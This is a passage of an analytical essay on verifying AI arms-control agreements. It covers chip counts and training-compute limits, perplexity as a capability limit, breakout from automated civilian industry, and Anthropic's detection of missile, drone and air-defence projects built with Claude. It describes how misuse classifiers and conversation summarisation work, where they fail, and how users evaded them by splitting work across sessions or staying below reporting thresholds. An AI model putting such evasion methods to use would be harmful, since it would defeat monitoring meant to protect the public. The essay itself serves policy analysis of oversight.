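The weakest point is undeclared older chips. Inspectors had the same problem with Iraq's enrichment plants. The table combines Scher and colleagues' training times with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what an outside observer could see.

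| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre container |
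| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Allowed without declaration |

Data centres get much harder to detect somewhere below 10,000 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base this on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open-source study can't establish the smallest site an intelligence agency could find. But none of these sites was hidden, and they don't think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

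Enough chips are missing to fill such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

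The draft's timetable for finding these chips is inconsistent. Article V gives states 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster. In an appendix on how to do this, the drafters expect clusters of 100 chips or more to take 100 days and smaller ones up to two years. The appendix seems more realistic, since the drafters also expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors who suspect a hidden site could ask for a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a place that the state hasn't declared. The state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could face at most 20 such visits a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own soil. To compensate, the draft would grant asylum to whistleblowers and ban interference with spy satellites. In the United States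 and China, which have the most chips, these measures would probably matter more than the inspections.

### What an existing model may do

Scher and colleagues have good reasons to focus on training. It requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. An inspector can also enforce the main limit without understanding what a model is for, because a run of 10^25 FLOP is illegal whether its owner wants to cure cancer or design missiles. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

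A weapons group could therefore use AI to help design a cruise missile without breaking the agreement. It could rent time at a registered site and run an existing model, and inspectors would correctly record the work as permitted inference. The draft doesn't ban designing missiles, so the group would have nothing to hide from the coalition. The draft's restrictions on AI research also exempt work on specific applications.

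The group might not need a registered site. Nobody has to declare a cluster of sixteen H100s, which has 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that takes up roughly 700 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to stop people using models that are already public.

The group could also teach the model about weapons. A common rule of thumb is that the FLOP needed for training equal six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it learns from. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the 10^22 limit allows 10^22 / (6 × 10^11), or about 17 billion tokens. That is more than 100,000 books' worth of text, and probably more than everything written about missile design.

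The draft treaty comes close to monitoring end use only in its rules for larger training runs. Inspectors see all the data for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so they would have a fair chance of noticing a large collection of papers on nerve agents. The technical body may also test the finished model for dangerous abilities in particular fields. A careful group would avoid these checks by staying below 10^22 FLOP or by using a general model that is already good enough at chemistry.

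The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at military and other sensitive sites than at commercial ones, because armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. This concession is sensible if the only aim is to detect someone training a superintelligence, but it means that inspectors would see least at the sites where weapons work is most likely. Inspectors on a challenge inspection are also allowed to report only what is relevant to the agreement, so a team that found a missile design apparently could not report it.

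The whistleblower protection is broader than the rest of the draft. It covers people who report any activity that poses "a serious risk of human extinction", whether or not it breaks the agreement. That might include engineering a pandemic, but it wouldn't include building an ordinary missile.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the gap, writing that "it is unclear how difficult it would be to monitor AI inference activities" and, elsewhere, that controlling inference "would require more invasive measures". They are concerned about inference used for AI research that brings superintelligence closer, rather than for weapons work, but an inspector would face much the same difficulty with both. They note that many AI companies already look for users who are trying to make biological weapons, but that it's unclear how comprehensive this screening is.

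They propose stopping early, before anyone trains a model whose ordinary use could be catastrophic. If such a model already exists, they say, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". In August 2025 they judged that it wasn't obvious existing models could do research well enough to advance superintelligence much. That judgment looks less safe now. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. An agreement would leave in use every model that companies release before it takes effect.

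The draft treaty would still limit how much AI could help a covert weapons programme, though it would not help anyone find one. If it worked, nobody could build a model much better at designing weapons than those that exist when the treaty starts. Scher and colleagues list the misuse of powerful AI among the other risks that a halt would reduce.

### Limits based on capability

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, so a direct measure of capability might do better. OpenAI has proposed one. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI companies should compare their models by *perplexity*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can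 get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Perplexity was the suggested measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Before each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers take the probability p it gave to the actual next token and average −ln(p) over the whole passage. This average is the *loss*, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. The loss is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice between four equally likely tokens.

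Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP counts because it also reflects better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to compute for this reason. McCandlish's figures support this, since some of the best models of 2026 would look unremarkable if judged by compute alone.

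Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises these drawbacks.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

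Companies could also cheat easily by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would give any token containing a Z a probability p near zero. The loss on that token is −ln(p), which is enormous when p is close to zero, so a few words like "zebra" in the test text would make the model's perplexity much worse. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways to slow AI down.

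Kaplan's third worry is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. He would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Kaplan seems right that his additional measures would make a better speed limit. But they wouldn't help much with covert weapons work, because they measure models and don't show what people use them for. A test of knowledge about nerve agents would show which models deserve closer monitoring, but someone would still have to monitor their use.

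Perplexity is especially uninformative here because it averages over a great deal of text. If one token in 100,000 concerns weapons, a model could become far better at predicting those tokens and its overall perplexity would hardly change. The reported perplexity also wouldn't change if a group trained an existing model further on weapons, because developers measure it before any such training.

### Whether AI can be counted

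The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objected in July 2026 to treating AI like a weapon under arms control. It argued that AI is a form of industrial competition, with no equivalent of missiles for inspectors to count.

Counting chips is a good way to monitor an agreement about creating new models. Each chip is a physical object with a serial number, only a few factories can make the best ones, and large training runs need thousands of them. Finding the chips that already exist is difficult, but inspectors know what they are looking for.

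The objection is much stronger when applied to end use. Diverted uranium goes missing from the stock, but a chip can be used for missile design without leaving its rack. Arms controllers have sometimes solved this kind of problem by keeping military and civilian equipment apart. The START I treaty, for instance, banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites. Scher and colleagues borrow the idea by asking states to keep AI chips away from other computers. That makes the chips easier to monitor, but the same chips could still do both military and civilian work.

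Existing commitments are much weaker than the draft treaty. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

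Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China didn't sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

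None of these verifies end use. The auditors under the White House Accord might come closest, if the standards turn out to cover how companies look for weapons work among their customers. Even then, they would be checking a company's procedures, which wouldn't cover a government running an open-weight model on its own chips, because it isn't a customer.

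## Civilian industry that could be turned to weapons

A state might have no weapons programme when monitoring begins. It could use AI and robots to expand its civilian factories, report the growth honestly, and switch some of the factories to weapons years later. This case is the hardest for coarse-grained monitoring, because every count of chips, power and industrial output could be accurate until the switch.

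### How fast automated industry might grow

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how AI could make physical production grow much faster than it does today. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it could advise them as they worked. Later, robots would replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories. Eventually, tiny machines would do the building.

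Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply rough gains of twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. These gains probably overlap, since part of running a firm well is hiring good workers. But even a fivefold gain would matter to a monitor, because it wouldn't require many new buildings, and satellite images might show little change except a lot more lorries.

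Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robot factories could double by asking how long today's factories would take to produce their own value in new factories. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (they write billions, but must mean trillions). Dividing the second figure by the first gives a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this to roughly one year, mainly because they think AI would run the factories better. The size of that improvement is a guess, and in one appendix they conclude "a few years" instead. They describe the whole note as rough.

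Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses better data: the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, and the equipment each one owns. If robots did all the work and all output went into building more capacity, growth would depend only on how fast machines could make more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which sets out the calculation, adds the obstacles to this growth one by one. The table shows the results for factories that run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

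| Obstacle added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to install | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

All five rows assume that AI and robots can do every job in the industries concerned, which Binder says current AI systems aren't close to doing. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would sharply raise growth, but their result depends on the same condition. Even if the necessary AI arrived tomorrow, Binder expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly.

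*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world produced 16,000 humanoid robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones in 2025. Output of humanoids was doubling every six months, but from almost nothing. Output of drones was doubling every 33 months, and that of robotic arms about every eight years. The world's supply of precision gears would currently limit humanoids to about 500,000 a year, and a new factory takes at least six months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers run the expansion, so AI could eventually expand production faster than they estimate. Still, a yearly doubling of all industry looks very unlikely in the next few years.

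Rapid growth through automation, if it happened, would remove one of the traditional warnings of rearmament, which is that a country preparing for war shifts resources from consumer goods into metals and machinery. In the fastest-growing version of the automated economy, machinery rises from about 1% of output to 17% and primary metals from 0.6% to 7%, without any military purpose.

### Bombers and drones

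Industry has switched to weapons quickly before. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. That is a doubling about every nine months for five years, faster than any row in the table above. Output of a single product can grow faster than a whole economy because factories can divert workers, metal and machine tools from everything else. Denain and Rivière calculate that American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before wartime mobilisation and 2.8 a year afterwards.

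Converting a single company took longer. In January 1941, Ford's managers went to see how an aircraft company built the B-24 bomber, and two months later workers began clearing woodland at Willow Run in Michigan for a new factory, according to Sherman in a local newspaper. According to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, The Henry Ford museum's history of the site, the government kept changing the bomber's design, and each change meant expensive alterations to the assembly line. In 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run". It reached full speed in April 1944, when it built 453 bombers in 468 working hours.

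Ford needed about three years, and it converted its managers and methods more than its buildings. Another version of *Willow Run Bomber Plant* puts the peak workforce at over 42,000, so a foreign government could probably have noticed the plant without inspectors. Converting an existing car plant is quicker today, and Denain and Rivière estimate 6 to 10 months for an American one, based partly on a Ford plant in Louisville that changed from petrol to electric vehicles.

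Small drone production can switch to military use much faster, because military drones share many parts with civilian ones. Fulco reports in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones in 2022. Much of the early production took place in workshops rather than factories. President Volodymyr Zelensky first promised a million drones a year. By July 2026 he was claiming 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

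Ukrainian companies can also change what they make very quickly. In ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), an analyst in Kyiv says makers can redesign drones and domestically made parts within days, while changes to foreign parts can take months. Ukraine still imports most of its magnets, battery cells and thermal sensors. An outsider trying to slow a drone build-up would probably have more success focusing on these parts than on the workshops.

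### Noticing a switch in time

Whether monitoring can stop such a switch depends on timing:

detection time + response time < conversion time + production time

Timing starts when the owner begins to convert a factory. Conversion time is how long the retooling takes. Production time is how long the factory then needs to make enough weapons to matter. Detection time ends when other states are confident about what is happening, and response time ends when their reaction takes effect.

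Suppose a car plant needs eight months to retool and four more to build a useful number of armoured vehicles, or twelve months in all. (The numbers here and below are illustrative.) If inspectors notice the new tools after two months and other states need six months to respond, the response comes in time, at eight months. Monitors who rely on annual industrial statistics might need a year just to notice.

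For drones, the condition is much harder to meet. An industry that makes 10 million drones a year makes about 27,000 a day. If it needs a week to change the design, and the army wants 500,000, the whole switch takes 7 + 18 = 25 days. Even if inspectors raised the alarm on the first day, other states would have little time to respond, so they would need to prepare their response beforehand.

Monitoring is still useful if it misses the deadline, because faster detection leaves a rival less far behind. Suppose the rival has an industry of the same size and converts it in response. It will stay behind by the time it took to notice, which amounts to about 820,000 drones if that was 30 days and about 140,000 if it was five. Nobody knows how many drones it would take to win a war, so it is unclear whether the smaller gap is tolerable.

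Estimates of how long civilian factories would take to convert to weapons production would help other states judge how much warning they could hope for. In *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) propose a similar measure for data centres. They call it "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to put computing to national use and the moment the capacity is ready.

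### Hiding a diversion in a growing industry

A government might instead secretly take a small share of production. Suppose again that the country makes 10 million civilian drones a year, but that output doubles every year and the army takes 5%. An industry that doubles yearly grows by 5% in log₂(1.05) = 0.07 years, or about 26 days. To outside observers, the country looks about 26 days behind where it would otherwise be. A late factory opening or a shortage of motors could easily cause a delay of that length.

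But 5% of 10 million is 500,000 drones. Because the industry is growing, the army would collect about 720,000 in the first year and twice as many in the second. In the opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) mentions an American plan to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. He also writes that Ukraine uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. At that rate, 500,000 drones would last for 25 to 50 days of heavy fighting.

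The example doesn't depend much on the assumption of yearly doubling. At the current 33-month doubling time for drones, 5% is still about ten weeks of growth. Denain and Rivière think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027, and 5% of the lower figure is 5 million.

To reveal the diversion, production figures would have to be accurate to within a few per cent. Published drone figures are far less accurate. Ferguson puts expected Chinese production in 2026 at between 8 and 15 million, a range fourteen times as wide as the 500,000 diverted drones. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That would be a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it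 measures deliveries rather than production. Official statistics may well be more accurate than press figures, but the government hiding the diversion would also compile them.

Setting the limit as a fixed number of drones would at least make the inspectors' task clear. Nuclear inspectors already use a fixed limit, called the significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium however much a state owns. Suppose states agreed that inspectors must be able to detect 100,000 drones. That is 1% of the output of an industry making 10 million a year. If output doubled twice more, it would be 0.25%, and the inspectors' measurements would have to become four times as accurate to detect the same number.

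### Capacity that nobody has yet decided to use

A government that hasn't decided to build weapons has no diversion to hide. If a company builds a factory for parcel drones in 2027 and the army takes it over in 2030, an inspector who found no weapons work there in 2028 was right, and better access wouldn't have changed the finding. At Biopreparat, by contrast, weapons work went on alongside vaccine work, and an inspector with enough access might have found it.

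Other states may still have good reason to worry about the factory even if they believe every inspection report, since arms controllers have to consider *breakout*, a fast switch from permitted activity to producing weapons. Binder points out that American war planners paid for early versions of his tables to learn how quickly industry could produce arms. He calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Davidson and Hadshar likewise think that a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage if industry grew fast enough.

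States could try to agree on limits to industrial capacity itself. Binder thinks this would be very hard, because a country that allowed the robots would become far richer within a few years than one that didn't. He seems right, especially since the same limit would restrict the building of houses and hospitals.

A more modest agreement could aim to slow conversion. Governments might promise to keep explosives and weapons tooling away from civilian plants, limit stocks of certain parts, and give notice before a large plant changes its product. These measures would not prevent a switch, but they would add weeks or months to the time it takes and give inspectors something specific to look for before anyone had made a weapon.

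### Weapons with no known warning signs

The examples so far have involved weapons that everybody would recognise, but Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI produced a kind that nobody expected. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went on patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners expected that submarine to face at the end of its service life.

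The ability to find submarines would matter because they deter a nuclear attack only as long as an enemy can't locate them. Three NATO countries and Russia depend on their submarines staying hidden. Yet an inspector looking for weapons would find no warhead or missile. The crucial device might be a very sensitive magnetic sensor, which could pass for scientific equipment.

Pruet and colleagues worry that AI might make such discoveries "in a datacenter with minimal observability". Major military research used to need many scientists and a lot of money, which gave other countries some idea of what was coming. If AI did more of the work, an outsider might see only a data centre running as usual. Being able to read the requests to the AI system would only partly solve the problem, because a classifier trained to flag questions about missiles and nerve agents would probably not flag a question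 about superconductors.

The tenfold acceleration is a supposition, and Pruet and colleagues say that very few studies have measured how much AI speeds up science. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AI could slow science down by helping researchers get good predictions out of wrong theories. Binder notes that AI systems have begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, so discovery inside a data centre is possible in some fields. But developing an undersea sensor also requires someone to build it and test it at sea.

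### The traces that weapons leave

A good objection to the whole argument of this section is that a design and a spare factory aren't enough to produce a usable weapon. A state also needs materials, tests, trained people and deployment, all of which other states might notice.

The objection is strong for nuclear weapons, because inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, and fairly strong for undersea sensing. Pruet and colleagues explain that superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, and that higher-temperature versions would be easier to use at sea. AI has shown promise in the search for such materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote. A state that found one would still have to manufacture the material and spread sensors over large areas of ocean. It could perhaps keep the discovery secret, but it probably couldn't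 hide the deployment if somebody realised what the sensors were for.

Some advances can be used without outsiders seeing it. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before it appeared in published research. A new code-breaking method could also stay hidden, since using it requires only computers.

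For drones, the objection is weaker:

- **Materials.** Most of the parts are ordinary. Explosives are the best thing to look for. If each drone carried a kilogram, 500,000 drones would need 500 tonnes. Ferguson thinks explosives are relatively easy to conceal, which is surely true of small amounts but less so of this one. However, an army can legitimately own explosives, and could fit them after the drones left the factory.
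- **Testing.** Chinese companies already put on public displays with more than 30,000 coordinated drones, according to Ferguson. A military test of the same control software could look like entertainment.
- **Training and deployment.** Ferguson thinks the ability to organise and deploy drones may matter more than the number a country can make. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues much the same about military AI in general. An army that had never used its 500,000 drones would therefore be less formidable than the number suggests, and large exercises would be hard to hide. But Binder expects automated weapons to need fewer and fewer soldiers, which would leave fewer people to train and fewer who might talk.

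Even clear traces may come too late. Training and deployment delay a state's use of its new weapons, which gives monitors more time. But if monitors notice nothing until exercises begin, the factories will already have built the weapons, and only weeks will remain for a response.

### What inspectors would have to record in a plant

To do better than this, monitors would need detailed records from individual factories. The table lists the most useful records for a drone plant and how the plant's owner might get around them.

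| What inspectors record | What it could reveal | How the owner could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts bought, drones shipped and parts scrapped | Drones missing from the accounts | Exaggerate the scrap |
| Serial number and buyer of every drone | Sales to the army or a front company | Have a genuine customer hand them over later |
| Designs, and the software on each drone | A mount for a warhead, or targeting software | Add these after delivery |
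| Tools installed and products scheduled | Preparations for a switch | Prepare at another site |
| Stocks of parts, and time needed to change product | How much warning a switch would give | Leave the stocks with a supplier |

The first row works like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep. Suppose a factory reports making 95,000 four-motor drones last month, and its suppliers' records show that it bought 400,000 motors. Those drones used 380,000 of them. If the factory normally scraps 2% of its motors, that explains another 8,000. The other 12,000 are either in the storeroom or in 3,000 unreported drones. A factory that had made 5,000 extra drones could hide them all by claiming 5% scrap, so inspectors would also need to see the broken motors.

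These accounts wouldn't catch a drone that the factory reported correctly and the buyer later armed. This is likely because civilian and military drones are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would have to follow at least a sample of drones to their users. They would also have to watch almost continuously, because yearly visits are little use when a company can redesign its product in days. This monitoring would expose a lot of commercial information, including designs, suppliers and customers.

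Automation might make the records easier to get. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a factory in which AI directs the workers. Such a factory would already film much of the work and store the instructions for each job. An inspector with access to that material could reconstruct almost everything the factory had made. But the owner would control the recordings and could edit them, so inspectors would still need some cameras and counters of their own.

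## Weapons engineers found through their use of Claude

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can read what people ask the model to do, while inspectors would have to install cameras and count parts to learn what a factory makes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, is the best public evidence so far of how much weapons work a company can find by reading requests.

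Investigators at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found six cases in which people were using Claude in connection with conventional weapons, such as missiles and armed drones. In two cases, the users were buying goods or gathering intelligence, and in the other four they were designing weapons or writing software for them. As Anthropic points out, governments, UN panels and outside investigators have in the past uncovered such work from recovered hardware and public sources. Hardware can be recovered only after someone has built the weapon.

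### The four projects

Only one of the four projects is known to have reached a field test. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group's test of the guided rocket apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why.

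An outsider would normally learn of such a test by seeing the launch or finding the wreckage, but Anthropic seems to have learned of it from the engineers' own questions. It describes its view of the overall programme as limited, and has no evidence that the group got a working weapon into service. Requests for software don't show whether the group had the engines, explosives or money for a 2,000 km missile. Anthropic doesn't name the group. The Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that the Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran, control the area, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says it is clear from the context that they are the group involved.

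A Russian team had made less progress on a swarm of attack drones. It was designing the drones to choose their own targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. The team had tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anyone who read the sessions could see the purpose, because the team kept using a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as its demonstration target. The team started this work in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity the company stopped by the end of August, so the project ran for at most three and a half months before the ban.

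Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who picked one at random would probably have found nothing wrong. The team said it had funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two other state bodies. Anthropic couldn't verify this, and judged that the team members were freelancers with ties to a regional university, not a state entity. Reading the team's requests wasn't enough to establish whether a government was behind the project, which is what an arms-control inspector would most want to know.

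A user in China built twelve versions of a program for jamming radar and deciding which of an opponent's air defences to suppress first. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Before that change, a reader could have known that the software was military but not whom it was for. Anthropic believes the user was a defence researcher with links to Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The user had also connected the program to a second AI model on an internal network, where Anthropic couldn't monitor its use.

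The fourth project was mostly a proposal, more than 200 pages long, for a system to defend ships and submarines against torpedoes. Another user in China was preparing it, apparently to sell the system to the Chinese navy. After each draft, the user had Claude review the proposal as a hostile expert, then improved it. Claude also wrote parts of the control software. Anthropic found the project only after many drafts, but still earlier than a satellite could have, since a proposal normally comes before any hardware. Anthropic couldn't identify the company involved, and it's unclear from the conversations whether the navy accepted the proposal.

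Counting chips or training runs would not have revealed any of the four projects. Claude runs in commercial data centres far from Yemen, and an inspector at one of them would have correctly recorded the work as inference. The Russian team also trained its own small model on a rented machine to recognise targets in video, but training such a model normally takes far less than the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require notice.

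### How the monitoring works

The monitoring begins with classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that these are versions of Claude that the company has prompted or trained to spot one kind of violation each. Several can run during a conversation. If one flags a request, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, or stop Claude from answering.

Anthropic has published test results for one classifier, which is designed to detect work on nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude models and then gave the company a list of warning signs that separate weapons questions from questions about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic tested the resulting classifier on several hundred invented prompts. It flagged 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and none of the others.

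The absence of false alarms does not show that the classifier never makes them. It was right about 96.2% of all prompts, and the two percentages together imply that roughly 73% of the prompts were about weapons. If there were fewer than 1,000 prompts, then fewer than about 270 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100 would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of 270.

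Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a very low rate of false alarms can produce many more false alarms than real detections. Suppose ten conversations in a million are real attempts to design a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would catch nine or ten of the attempts but also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations. In actual use, Anthropic's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East.

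The company corrected those mistakes with *hierarchical summarisation*, in which a program summarises each conversation and then analyses the summaries together. The added context showed that the users were talking about current events. The method can also reveal a weapons project that looks harmless in any single exchange. This was important in the weapons cases because the users hid their purpose, for example by dividing the work between many sessions.

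Human investigators also look for unusual account activity, compare it with outside information and watch forums where people discuss misuse. Anthropic says its internal investigations found all four weapons projects. It banned every account it could link to the projects and, where it thought appropriate, shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. It has since launched new classifiers for weapons development and powerful explosives. Not having these earlier may partly explain why the Yemeni group got so much help.

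This kind of investigation is only possible if someone has kept the conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that checking each exchange separately and then deleting it isn't enough. Yet the company has agreed to store nothing for some business customers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since June 2026 the company has required 30 days of storage for its most powerful models, the Mythos class, although it now exempts some customers. Other models stay under their old terms, and the people in the four weapons cases all used those, so the new rule wouldn't have covered them. Thirty days of storage also wouldn't capture all of a project lasting several months, unless a classifier had flagged the early conversations and so kept them from deletion.

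Under a newer scheme, large customers will be able to keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems will still look for misuse, but Anthropic will send the warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. This makes sense for a bank worried about stolen passwords or a rogue employee, but it wouldn't help if the customer were the weapons group, because the group would receive the warnings about its own activity.

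### How much the company may have missed

Nobody can calculate from the four cases what share of weapons projects Anthropic catches, because the company chose them as examples of the most notable and novel misuse it had found. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and overturned 42,000 of those bans after 398,000 appeals. It doesn't say how many of the bans involved weapons. Even if it did, the figure would count only the people it caught, who were probably less careful than those it missed.

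Planted tests would give a better estimate of the detection rate. Anthropic reports that its nuclear classifier flagged deliberately suspicious requests from its own testers, who didn't know it was running. The company could go further and have testers run, say, 20 fake weapons projects for several months. If investigators found 12 of them, the detection rate would be 60%, at least for projects that resembled the fakes.

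The evidence also comes from one company, Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in looking vigilant, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check its conclusions. But the report includes a good deal that is embarrassing to the company, such as the help Claude gave to a missile programme, so the basic facts seem fairly credible. The judgments about who the users were and whom they worked for are less certain, and Anthropic presents them as assessments.

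A project can continue after it is found. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work offline without Claude, and presumably still has the code that Claude wrote. The Chinese air-defence researcher still had a model on an internal network. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a similar case in Mali, where a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system that ran on local models, so banning the account didn't affect it. In one of the report's biology cases, the operator was back on Claude within days.

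Another drawback of banning a weapons group is that the company can no longer see the group's work. If Anthropic had let the Yemeni engineers carry on, it might have learned about their next test, but only by continuing to help them build a missile. It's hard to fault the company for choosing the ban. A government with other ways of watching the group might sometimes prefer to wait before acting.

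### When no provider is watching

Users who lose access to Claude can turn to an open-weight model. Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) on the same day as the threat report. It compares several Claude models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

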